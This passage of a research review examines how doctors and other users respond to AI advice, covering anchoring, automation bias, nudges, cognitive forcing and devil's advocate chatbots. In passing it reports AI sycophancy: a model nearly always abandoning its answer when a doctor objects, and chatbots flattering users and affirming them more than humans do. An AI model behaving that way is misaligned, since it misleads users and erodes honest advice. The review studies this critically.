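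The clearest evidence of anchoring is the effect of a red triangle that the software put beside any finding the AI rated at least 60% likely. Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions from the start reported 20% of the findings rated just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it. Among radiologists who answered before seeing the predictions, the increase was smaller, from 25% to 40%. The AI's estimates were nearly the same on either side of the threshold, so much of the larger increase must have come from the triangle.

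Committing to an answer first made the radiologists less likely to adopt the AI's mistakes, but also less likely to accept its corrections. They changed only 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They also found the AI less useful than the other group did. Average time per X-ray was almost the same in both groups.

Doctors sometimes revise a first answer more readily. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer skin disease questions before seeing an AI's answer and its sources. The physicians then corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers (a correction rate of 51%) and changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones (a backfire rate of 4.4%). Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, though doctors were much more easily misled when a cited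 source seemed to support a wrong answer.

The physicians had to judge whether each source supported the AI's answer before giving their final answer, while Fogliato's radiologists saw only a probability and a flag. This may explain why the physicians revised so much more, but the studies differ in many other ways. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* offers some support for this explanation. In that experiment, physicians diagnosed most accurately and were better at telling good advice from bad when the AI's advice came after their own diagnosis. The researchers attribute this to physicians reading the case more closely and engaging more with the AI's reasons.

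Having doctors give their opinion first does not consistently reduce their agreement with the AI. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who formed a diagnosis before seeing the AI's diagnosis agreed with the AI more than doctors who used it throughout.

A larger experiment outside medicine suggests that judging first does protect people from misleading advice. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomised trainee teachers to judge classroom problems before or after seeing an AI's recommendation. When the recommendation was misleading, those who judged first had 1.9 times the odds of a correct final answer. When it was good, their odds were 0.82 times those of the other group (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13). That difference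 could be due to chance, but judging first may also make people benefit less from good advice.

A doctor who gives her diagnosis first can still influence the AI's answer. If the software sends her diagnosis along with the case, as in Everett's AI-second workflow, the AI may repeat it.

### The AI answers before it sees the doctor's view

Having the AI answer first, from the case alone, keeps the doctor's opinion from influencing that answer. Lopez and colleagues recommend this order for models that conform readily. It was also slightly faster in Everett's trial, and it suits a doctor who doesn't know where to start.

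The drawback of showing the doctor the AI's answer straight away is that she may anchor on it. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* describes an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with or without AI predictions and the patient's history. When they saw both, they paid less attention to the history and stayed closer to the AI's prediction. Some of that was reasonable, because a good prediction leaves less for the history to add. But the history's value fell by about 2.6 times as much as a Bayesian calculation could justify. This matters because the history may contain information that the AI doesn't have.

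People do not necessarily defer to an AI more than to a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that the odds of a second radiologist overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from an AI rather than a person. Even so, putting the AI first would have led to more women being recalled for further tests (20.8% against 16.8%), after the results were adjusted to match the cancer rate in normal screening.

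Showing the AI's answer first also makes it hard to measure whether the AI helps. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* discusses 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84% of the time. The figure doesn't show that the AI was right, because the clinicians could see the list when they chose.

### Two independent answers and a comparison

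Software can keep the doctor and the model from influencing each other by running the model on the case alone and hiding its result until the doctor has recorded her diagnosis. Everett's AI-second workflow relied on an instruction to keep the two opinions separate, but withholding the doctor's answer from the model until it has finished is more dependable. The model can run in the background, so the doctor mainly spends extra time writing down a diagnosis and reading about any disagreement.

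In Chanda's study, the AI disagreed with at least 171 of the physicians' 215 wrong first answers (80%) and only 48 of their 521 right ones (9%), so an assistant that spoke up only when the answers differed would have challenged the physicians far more often when they were wrong. But the questions were multiple-choice, which makes disagreement easy to detect. With free-text diagnoses, the software would also have to determine whether, for example, "heart failure" and "fluid on the lungs" conflict.

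In most of these trials, the doctor had to settle any disagreement by weighing the AI's answer against her own. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested an alternative called a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI answer separately and a tie-breaker makes an independent decision if they differ. This was more accurate overall than showing people the AI's advice. However, it requires another judgement for every disagreement, which in an emergency department could mean interrupting a colleague.

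The AI's answers also stop being independent once it discusses the case with the doctor. It may abandon its first answer when she objects, as GPT-4o nearly always did. Keeping that answer on screen would at least let her see the change and check whether she had offered new evidence or only repeated her view.

Comparing answers can't correct an error that the doctor and the AI share. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), all five AI systems got the leading diagnosis wrong in eight of 150 primary care cases. In seven of those eight, every physician who answered also got it wrong. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* makes the same point about eye screening, where another reader can correct the AI's errors only if the human readers don't share them.

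A doctor and a model can also make the same error because they share an anchor. Lopez and colleagues removed clinicians' reasoning from their cases before showing them to the models, but real records contain a lot of it. A model reading the breathless patient's notes would see the triage nurse's "heart failure" just as the doctor did, and the two might agree only because both had read it. The software could remove the nurse's diagnosis from the reason for the visit before the model reads it.

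## Prompts that make doctors question AI advice

Software can keep a doctor's opinion and an AI's separate only until she reads the AI's answer. She may then accept it without enough scrutiny, which researchers call *automation bias*. This is the reverse of sycophancy, in which the model gives way to the user. Designers have tried to prevent automation bias with warnings, confidence signals and enforced delays. These prompts make the doctor challenge the AI instead of herself, but they carry a similar risk. A prompt that lowers her trust in all advice will protect her from some of the AI's mistakes but also lead her to reject some of its corrections.

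### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) measured automation bias among 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors had access to the model's unaltered recommendations, and the other half had access to a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

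| Average score | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The reasoning score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. For the top diagnosis, doctors got full marks for the best answer and half marks for a reasonable alternative, according to the trial's registration on MedPath.

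These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include three cases with sound advice. If the planted errors did no harm in those three, scores on the other three fell by about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the averages also include doctors who never saw the errors.

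However, the trial compared doctors who saw planted errors with doctors who saw correct recommendations, not with doctors who had no advice. Part of the gap therefore comes from the first group not getting correct advice, and the trial can't show how many of them would have reached the right diagnosis alone.

Experienced doctors are less likely to follow wrong AI advice, but they still often do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

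### An accuracy figure and a coloured light

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training, in two groups, judged six cases. Both groups could consult the same ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. The treatment group also received a *behavioural nudge*, which changes how software presents a choice without restricting what people can decide.

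When a physician opened the recommendation, the nudge first showed her ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets. Below that, next to the recommendation, were a numerical rating and a coloured light. The colour depended on the average of confidence ratings for the recommendation from three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). According to the registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange otherwise.

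Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The marking scheme heavily weighted the final diagnosis. A copy of the registration at Syfrah (2026) lists 18 points for the best answer and one for each plausible diagnosis or correct piece of evidence. In Everett's trial, by contrast, most of the points were for evidence.

The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, so they don't separate the effect on wrong advice from the effect on correct advice. Very different combinations of these two effects would produce the same average, as these three invented examples show.

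| Change when advice is correct | Change when advice is wrong | Average in the trial (half wrong) | Average if 10% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5.0 | +10.2 | +7.6 | +5.5 |
| 0 | +15.2 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| −5.0 | +20.2 | +7.6 | −2.5 |

In the last example, the nudge protects doctors from errors the most but still lowers their average score in a clinic where the AI is usually right. The calculation assumes each effect stays the same when errors become rarer. Half the advice in the trial was deliberately wrong, which helps measure automation bias but makes any general increase in suspicion look better than it would be in practice.

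### Using one anchor to weaken another

Qazi and colleagues call the accuracy figure an "anchoring cue". They hoped that reminding physicians of ChatGPT's fallibility before showing its advice would stop them from anchoring on its diagnosis. Unlike the counterarguments in the car experiment, which pushed a valuation up or down, the figure gives no alternative diagnosis and can only change how much weight a doctor gives to ChatGPT's.

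Whether her trust rises or falls depends on what she believed before. A figure of 85% would lower the trust of a doctor who thought ChatGPT was nearly always right and raise the trust of one who thought it was right two-thirds of the time. The figure might also be wrong for the patients she sees. In the trial, ChatGPT's advice was sound in half of the cases, so any benchmark score above 50% would have encouraged too much trust. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of interface designs, users who saw a display of the AI's past performance still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong, and the researchers suspect that the display increased their reliance.

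The accuracy figure is also the same for every case, so only the rating and the coloured light can help a doctor tell good advice from bad. *Engaging with AI* is more favourable to signals like these, and reports that displaying the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. The physicians in the treatment group saw both parts of the nudge together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

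A coloured light can also become an anchor, as the red triangle did for Fogliato's radiologists. The physicians' light had equally sharp thresholds. With a usual accuracy of 85%, advice rated 84% would get a red light and advice rated 86% an orange one. Green required an average of exactly 100%, so a rating of 99% from a single model would turn the light orange even if the recommendation was correct.

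The light also depends on the three models detecting the error. One of them, GPT-5.1, rated advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This probably worked better with planted errors than it would with natural ones, because a model can often detect a mistake it would not have made itself. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, GPT-5.1 is likely to rate it as correct, and the other two models may make the same one. The light would then encourage the doctor to trust the wrong answer.

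### Two measures of reliance

To find out whether a prompt helps people tell good advice from bad, researchers need to separately measure how people respond to each. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, cites a definition of *appropriate reliance* as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference.

In their skin disease study, Chanda and colleagues measured reliance on AI advice with two rates. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people adopted correct advice when their own first answer was wrong. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it gets the reverse scores.

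The two rates are closely related to the correction rate and the backfire rate, but they count only cases where the AI's advice could have changed the result.

| Measure | Cases counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correction rate | Physician wrong at first (215) | 110 became right (51%) |
| Relative AI reliance | Physician wrong, AI right (171) | 110 adopted the AI's answer (64.3%) |
| Backfire rate | Physician right at first (521) | 23 became wrong (4.4%) |
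| Relative self-reliance | Physician right, AI wrong (48) | 31 kept their answer (64.6%) |

The last two rows describe the same physicians but give very different impressions. A backfire rate of 4.4% suggests that they were hard to mislead. In fact, they gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI contradicted it, or about 35%. The backfire rate was low mainly because the AI was seldom wrong when the physician was right. A less accurate AI would have spoiled many more answers even if the physicians had resisted it equally well. (The other six spoiled answers were cases where the AI had agreed with the physician, who changed the answer anyway.)

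The backfire rate better measures how much harm a system does in use, while relative self-reliance better indicates how its users would cope with a worse one. A prompt that raises self-reliance may still prevent very few errors if the AI rarely contradicts a correct doctor.

### Sources that seem to support the answer

The AI in Chanda's study listed the guideline and textbook passages it had based each answer on. Whether the physicians thought those passages supported the answer was closely related to what they did next.

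| Physicians' response | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Right at first, resisted incorrect advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians had good reason to take apparent support seriously, because the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supportive passage and on 66% of the others. But a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question. When physicians thought a passage supported a wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

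This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to prevent automation bias by making doctors check the evidence, because these physicians had to check it every time. Checking worked very well when they came away unconvinced, but when they misjudged a passage, it may have given them a reason to drop a correct answer.

The figures for incorrect advice come from only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not experimentally vary the quality of the sources. The relationship could also run partly the other way, since a physician who already finds an answer convincing may read its sources more generously. The researchers suggest that future systems tell doctors whether a passage proves the answer or only covers the same subject.

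The form of an explanation can matter as well. HealthManagement.org's *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases in an experiment. They improved most when the model explained its reasoning step by step, but a list of alternative diagnoses, which a designer might expect to reduce anchoring, made them more likely to follow incorrect advice. The incomplete checklists in Berlin also made students more confident.

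### Making people think before they see the advice

Designers of AI systems have also borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and otherwise suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates.

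Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- **On demand:** the suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- **Update:** the participant made a decision, then saw the suggestion and could change it.
- **Wait:** a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

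The table gives the share of answers that picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row is a rough calculation from the other two rows, using the AI's 75% accuracy.

| Questions | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers. But participants with no AI still did much better on the same questions, so forcing recovered only about half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. It also did not significantly improve overall accuracy. This may be because participants who had to think first seem to have lost about five points on the questions where the AI was right (last row), which were three times as common.

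Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate suggestion (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but not significantly so. They liked working without AI least. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly in accuracy or ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether people mind a delay more than having to commit to an answer first.

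Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI's advice was wrong, people performed best with the designs they trusted and liked least. They interpret this as a trade-off between how well a design works and how acceptable it is. But people who catch an AI making mistakes have good reason to trust it less, so some of the lower trust may result from the better performance.

Forcing also helped some people more than others. The researchers divided participants by *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. A fully correct answer named both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among participants who enjoy effortful thinking more. The rise from 3% to 6% among the rest was not significant. The people who benefited most were also the ones who trusted and liked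 the forcing designs significantly less than the immediate suggestion.

Later results have been mixed. Yan's trainee teachers resisted misleading advice better when they made their own judgment first. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by an AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

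*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. The effort of checking compared with solving may be a better guide for designers than the length of a delay. A doctor can look for swelling in one leg within seconds, but checking a page of reasoning about heart failure may take her as long as thinking through the case herself.

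### Better judgement or less trust

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether prompts improve people's judgement of advice or only make them trust it less. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and asked them to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was good and half bad.

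A control group saw ordinary advice. A second group saw the same advice with a fixed disclaimer that began, "Remember to verify this information". For a third group, the software highlighted words the model had generated with less certainty. The last group got the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

The prompts reduced over-reliance but generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. On the logic questions, highlighting and withholding the answer both made people significantly more likely to reject bad advice. People also followed less of the good advice, though that decrease was not significant. Only the disclaimer improved both the rejection of bad advice and the use of good advice, and only on the logic questions. No prompt significantly changed the accuracy of participants' final answers.

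Accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36% to 46% with AI advice, but it would have reached 62% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. In some conditions, participants' confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the AI than after a right one. Withholding the answer also took significantly more of their time.

A single fixed sentence did better than the more elaborate prompts, which is surprising because it contained no information about whether a particular answer was right. It may have encouraged people to check the reasoning, which they could do because the question contained everything they needed. Doctors can't always check so easily. Bo and colleagues also doubt that the effect would last, because people learn to ignore a warning that appears every time.

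The researchers' main measure of discrimination can be misleading. It divides the share of good advice that people follow by the share of bad advice they follow, so a value of 1 means they can't tell the difference. If people follow 60% of good advice and 40% of bad advice, a warning that lowers both by 20 percentage points raises the ratio from 1.5 to 2. The disclaimer's result on the logic questions does not have this problem, because people followed more of the good advice and less of the bad.

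Some people who seem good at resisting bad advice are mostly ignoring the AI. In an art task for non-experts, *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found that participants who performed better under misleading advice tended to perform worse when the AI was right (ρ = −0.42). The relationship was weaker among dermatology professionals. They kept their correct answers 85% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 65% in Chanda's study, but they adopted correct advice only 10% of the time, compared with 64% in Chanda's study.

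General distrust might still be acceptable if following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes this argument about India's community health workers. A worker who rejects a correct answer loses only the chatbot's help and falls back on her training, supervisors and colleagues, but if she accepts a wrong one, she may give a patient the wrong dose.

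The argument for these prompts is weaker when the doctor has already made a mistake. If she has settled on heart failure and the AI correctly suggests a clot, rejecting the advice leaves the diagnosis wrong and the clot untreated. A prompt that made her more suspicious of all AI advice would make this more likely.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing designs only in the small share of cases where software predicts they will substantially improve the decision. The software would need to account for the AI's uncertainty about the case and, they argue, for how much the user enjoys effortful thinking. For the doctor with the breathless patient, it would also need to account for her own diagnosis. If she and the AI disagree, slowing her down could help her compare the evidence, but a warning aimed only at the AI's answer would favour her own.

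## Devil's advocate chatbots and how people take to them

A *devil's advocate* is a person assigned to oppose whatever the rest of a group proposes. Managers use the role to stop groups from agreeing too quickly, and a language model can now fill it in any online discussion. The role is the clearest example of challenge by rule, because the advocate objects whether or not the proposal is flawed.

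*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) uses a very simple devil's advocate prompt for groups choosing between job applicants. It instructs a model to identify the candidate the group favours, pick a rival and give strong reasons for the rival in no more than 75 words. The model must not invent facts about the candidates or say which qualities matter most. But the prompt makes no exception for a group that has already picked the best applicant, so the model is reflexively contrarian even when its facts are accurate. In an emergency department, an assistant following the same rule would argue for an alternative to whatever diagnosis the doctor favoured, such as a clot when she wrote "heart failure", even if she was right.

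### Assigned and sincere dissent

People often make poor devil's advocates. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, cite research showing that people struggle to argue for things they don't believe, so their objections can be weak or superficial. Colleagues may also come to dislike them. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) notes that the technique encourages discussion but identifies the same two problems, citing Nemeth and colleagues (2001) and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002), among others.

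Both teams compared assigned dissent with sincere dissent. Nemeth and colleagues found that sincere dissenters led other people to think of more and better solutions than someone playing the part did. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues formed groups of three whose members either disagreed about the best option from the start or all favoured the same one, and they had some groups use a devil's advocate. Groups tend to ask mainly for further information that supports their favourite option, a form of confirmation bias. Real disagreement reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did.

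One reason may be that sincere people argue better. Another is that their disagreement is better evidence. A nurse who tells the doctor "I don't think this is heart failure" has probably noticed something, so she will speak up more often when the doctor is wrong, which is selective challenge. If a colleague would have objected to any diagnosis, his objection is no sign that this one is wrong, and the doctor can learn only from the facts the colleague mentions.

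When a chatbot plays devil's advocate, no colleague has to risk being disliked, and a model can argue fluently for either side. But a model told to object to everything is no more informative than a person given the same instructions. A model that reads the case independently and speaks up only when its answer differs from the doctor's is much closer to a sincere dissenter. In Chanda's skin disease study, for example, the AI disagreed with physicians far more often when they were wrong.

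### Objecting to an AI or to the group

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, ran one of the first tests of a language model in this role. Groups predicted risks and could see a recommendation from a separate AI system. The devil's advocate argued against either that recommendation or the group's majority view. Only some versions replied to what members said.

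The researchers found some evidence that groups relied on the AI's recommendation more appropriately with the versions that argued against it. The devil's advocate usually did not make the task feel like much more work, and participants thought the versions that replied to them were more cooperative and of higher quality. Han and Martelaro describe the result as an improvement in decisions "under the right conditions".

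What the chatbot objects to may matter because a group can check an objection to the AI's recommendation together, while an objection to the majority challenges people who have already stated their views. Chiang and colleagues used a model that is now several generations old. A current model would probably argue more persuasively, but that would help only when the position it challenged was wrong.

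### One junior against three seniors

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested whether an AI devil's advocate could help someone who already disagrees with more powerful colleagues. They put 96 Koreans into 24 online groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus, so disagreeing with them felt risky. Each group chose a team leader in one task and a contractor in the other, each from three options. The instructions steered the seniors toward a safe option and the junior toward a bold one.

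Every group did one task without AI. In the other task, half the groups had an agent based on GPT-4o. After every eight turns, the agent identified the majority opinion, expressed some sympathy with it and asked a gentle question that challenged it. The remaining groups had the same agent, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel.

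| Juniors' average rating (1–7) | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Thought the AI was fair | – | 5.58 | 4.00 |

Only 24 people played the junior, about 12 with each version of the agent, so these averages are rough.

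The AI's counterarguments rarely changed what a group decided. Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. Neither task had a correct answer, so the experiment can measure whether people thought their decisions were good but not whether the decisions improved.

Juniors were more satisfied with both the process and the outcome when the agent raised its own counterarguments. This is poor evidence that people like having a devil's advocate challenge them, because the agent was challenging the seniors, which gave the junior an ally. One junior said, "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out from the group."

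The agent opposed the seniors' opinion, but their ratings of the discussion hardly fell. Some seniors saw its objections as a positive influence, while others paid little attention. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. Objections that people ignore do little to reduce goodwill, but they don't correct anything either.

Lee and colleagues had expected the private channel to help juniors most, but juniors who had it felt less safe and more marginalised than they did without any AI. Many had hoped their opinion would carry more weight if it came from the AI. In effect, the software made their sincere dissent look like assigned dissent, and they saw the seniors dismiss it. They also had to decide what to tell the agent and wait for its next turn to speak, and they felt more pressed for time.

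A hospital could easily make the same mistake. If a nurse doubts a consultant's diagnosis, an assistant could pass on her doubt without naming her. But if the assistant also objects to everything else, the consultant won't know that this objection came from someone who examined the patient. Passing on the finding that worried her, such as a swollen left leg, would at least give the consultant something to check.

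### Pushback on a student's design

Han and Martelaro tested a harsher agent on people working alone. They asked 45 design students to redesign a city website where residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti. The students worked on a first proposal for 20 to 30 minutes, spent about 15 minutes on one of three activities, and then revised the proposal.

One group thought over their proposals without guidance. Another read steps for thinking about conflicts between the people the website would affect. The third used a GPT-4.1 agent that put four sticky notes on each student's digital whiteboard. Each note named someone with a stake in the website and gave an objection they might have to the proposal. Students tagged the notes as useful or not. They could also list decisions they wanted to keep and areas where they wanted more criticism, and the agent then added four more notes.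 The researchers made its tone adversarial because professional designers had told them that constructive conflict needs to be somewhat confrontational.

| Compared with | Students who used the agent |
|---|---|
| Unguided reflection | Reported more reconsideration and made more improvements to their proposals |
| Written steps | Met more conflicting perspectives, and both added and discarded more ideas |

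The written steps also led to more reconsideration and improvements than unguided reflection, but they reduced the number of new ideas. Han and Martelaro adapted these steps from the agent's instructions. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the questions themselves, which a designer could print on a card.

It is harder to say whether the final proposals were better. There is no single correct way to redesign a website. Han and Martelaro mainly counted changes and asked the students about their thinking, and a student can make many changes without improving the website.

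The harsh tone doesn't seem to have put readers off the objections. In pilot tests, design students rated objections from GPT-4.1 on four qualities, including whether they represented other people's perspectives reasonably, and the averages ranged from 5.00 to 5.67 out of 7. But these students had volunteered to have a draft criticised, which is very different from a doctor getting an unrequested objection mid-shift.

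The students could also control what the agent criticised. This probably made the agent easier to tolerate, and it meant the second set of objections dealt with what each student considered unresolved. In diagnosis, such control could stop the agent from countering anchoring. If the doctor with the breathless patient could mark heart failure as settled, she would keep the agent from questioning that diagnosis just when premature closure made a challenge most useful.

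### What 438 people thought of three chatbots

Hall and Hart (2026) measured more directly how much people like a chatbot that challenges them. Their experiment appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*, and Jason Lee (2026) summarises it in Korean in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose AI that agrees"). Each of the 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them, romantic or otherwise, and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed the participant's view, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its usual settings.

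People who talked to the agreeing chatbot found it more appealing, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thoughts in more depth. Hall and Hart interpret these replies as a sign of greater *cognitive engagement*, the effort someone puts into reasoning about a problem. Jason Lee reports which chatbot did better on each measure but not by how much, so we can't tell from his summary how much less people liked the challenging one.

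As Jason Lee points out, none of this shows that anyone made a better decision. People may write longer replies because they are thinking harder or because they are defending themselves. Feeling that you have learned something is also weak evidence that you have. Doctors who tried O'Sullivan and Schofield's SLOW prompt felt that it made them more thoughtful, but it did not improve their diagnoses.

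The standard chatbot had about the same effects as the agreeing one on appeal, enjoyment and engagement. People who have never asked a chatbot to take their side may therefore be using one that tends to do so. Similarly, another study, by Cheng and colleagues, found that language models were on average 49% more likely than a human to affirm the user's point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

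Participants in Cheng's study preferred sycophantic models to more candid ones, even when the sycophantic models gave bad advice. They also became more convinced that they were right and less likely to apologise. Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026) adds that participants had more confidence in an AI that affirmed them than in one that told them they might be wrong. The researchers warn that companies have an incentive to keep a harmful feature that users enjoy. Training models on users' ratings can make the problem worse.

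Relationship problems may be an unusually hard test of how well people take to a chatbot that challenges them, because people who raise such problems often want comfort. A doctor asking about a breathless patient mostly wants the right answer and might mind an objection less, though she also has less time for it. Hall and Hart's participants had only one conversation, and Jason Lee suggests that a challenging chatbot might earn people's trust over months of use.

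### Separating the facts from the flattery

An agreeable chatbot usually gives facts that support the user's opinion and tells the user that the opinion is a good one. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments that looked at these two behaviors separately. The one-sided facts were the main reason people's attitudes became more extreme and more certain, while the validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation.

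This suggests that an assistant could drop the one-sided facts and keep much of the goodwill. It could tell the doctor that heart failure is a sensible first thought given the patient's history, then point out that the patient's recent surgery makes a clot more likely than usual. The agent in Lee's groups similarly offered sympathy before asking a question, while Han and Martelaro's was blunt. Neither team compared the two approaches using the same objections, so it is unclear how much goodwill the politer one preserves.

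Validation can go too far. If the assistant praises a wrong diagnosis warmly enough, the doctor may not notice the objection that follows. It would be safer to acknowledge specific evidence, such as the patient's history of heart failure, than to praise the conclusion.

In the same experiments, disagreeable chatbots made people's attitudes less extreme and less certain. That helps someone who is overconfident and wrong, but it may unsettle someone who is right. People also tended to see the disagreeable chatbots as highly biased and the sycophantic ones as unbiased. They were partly right about the disagreeable ones, since a chatbot that disagrees whatever the facts is biased. A chatbot that always agrees is biased too, but its bias is much harder for users to spot.

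### Liking, trust and justified reliance

Results like these are easy to misread because researchers use "acceptance" to mean several different things. *Liking* means enjoying an assistant and wanting to use it again. *Trust* means believing that its advice is good and fair. *Justified reliance*, also called appropriate reliance, means following advice only when it is right. People can like a chatbot without trusting it, or trust one whose advice is bad or unfair.

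How often people follow advice shows how much they rely on it, but not whether that reliance is justified. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 people, most of them from the researchers' extended networks, diagnose patients from short descriptions of symptoms. For each of eight cases, participants chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence, heard an AI recommendation and chose again. The researchers wrote a recommendation with a brief explanation for every option in advance, so the software could agree with four of each participant's answers and contradict the other four, whatever those answers were.

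Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the cases where the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% of those where it agreed. They also took longer to decide after a contradiction. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no detectable difference.

The researchers describe this pattern as confirmation bias. But people have little reason to change an answer they are told is right, so even perfectly reasonable people would change their answers more often when contradicted. Changing an answer nearly half the time when a system of unknown accuracy disagrees looks more like automation bias.

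The changes in confidence fit the researchers' description better. Participants became more confident when the AI agreed but hardly less confident when it contradicted them. The two changes aren't quite comparable, though, because many participants the AI contradicted had switched diagnoses and were rating their confidence in the new one.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues did not score any answer as correct, so they could not tell whether people were right to change their minds. As a rough example, suppose the software contradicted 100 first answers, 70 of them right, and people changed their answers 45.7% of the time whether they were right or wrong. They would abandon 32 correct answers and 14 wrong ones, and they would replace some of those 14 with the other wrong answer. People who are right may resist more strongly than this, as Chanda's physicians did, but these participants were not doctors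 and had little knowledge to draw on.

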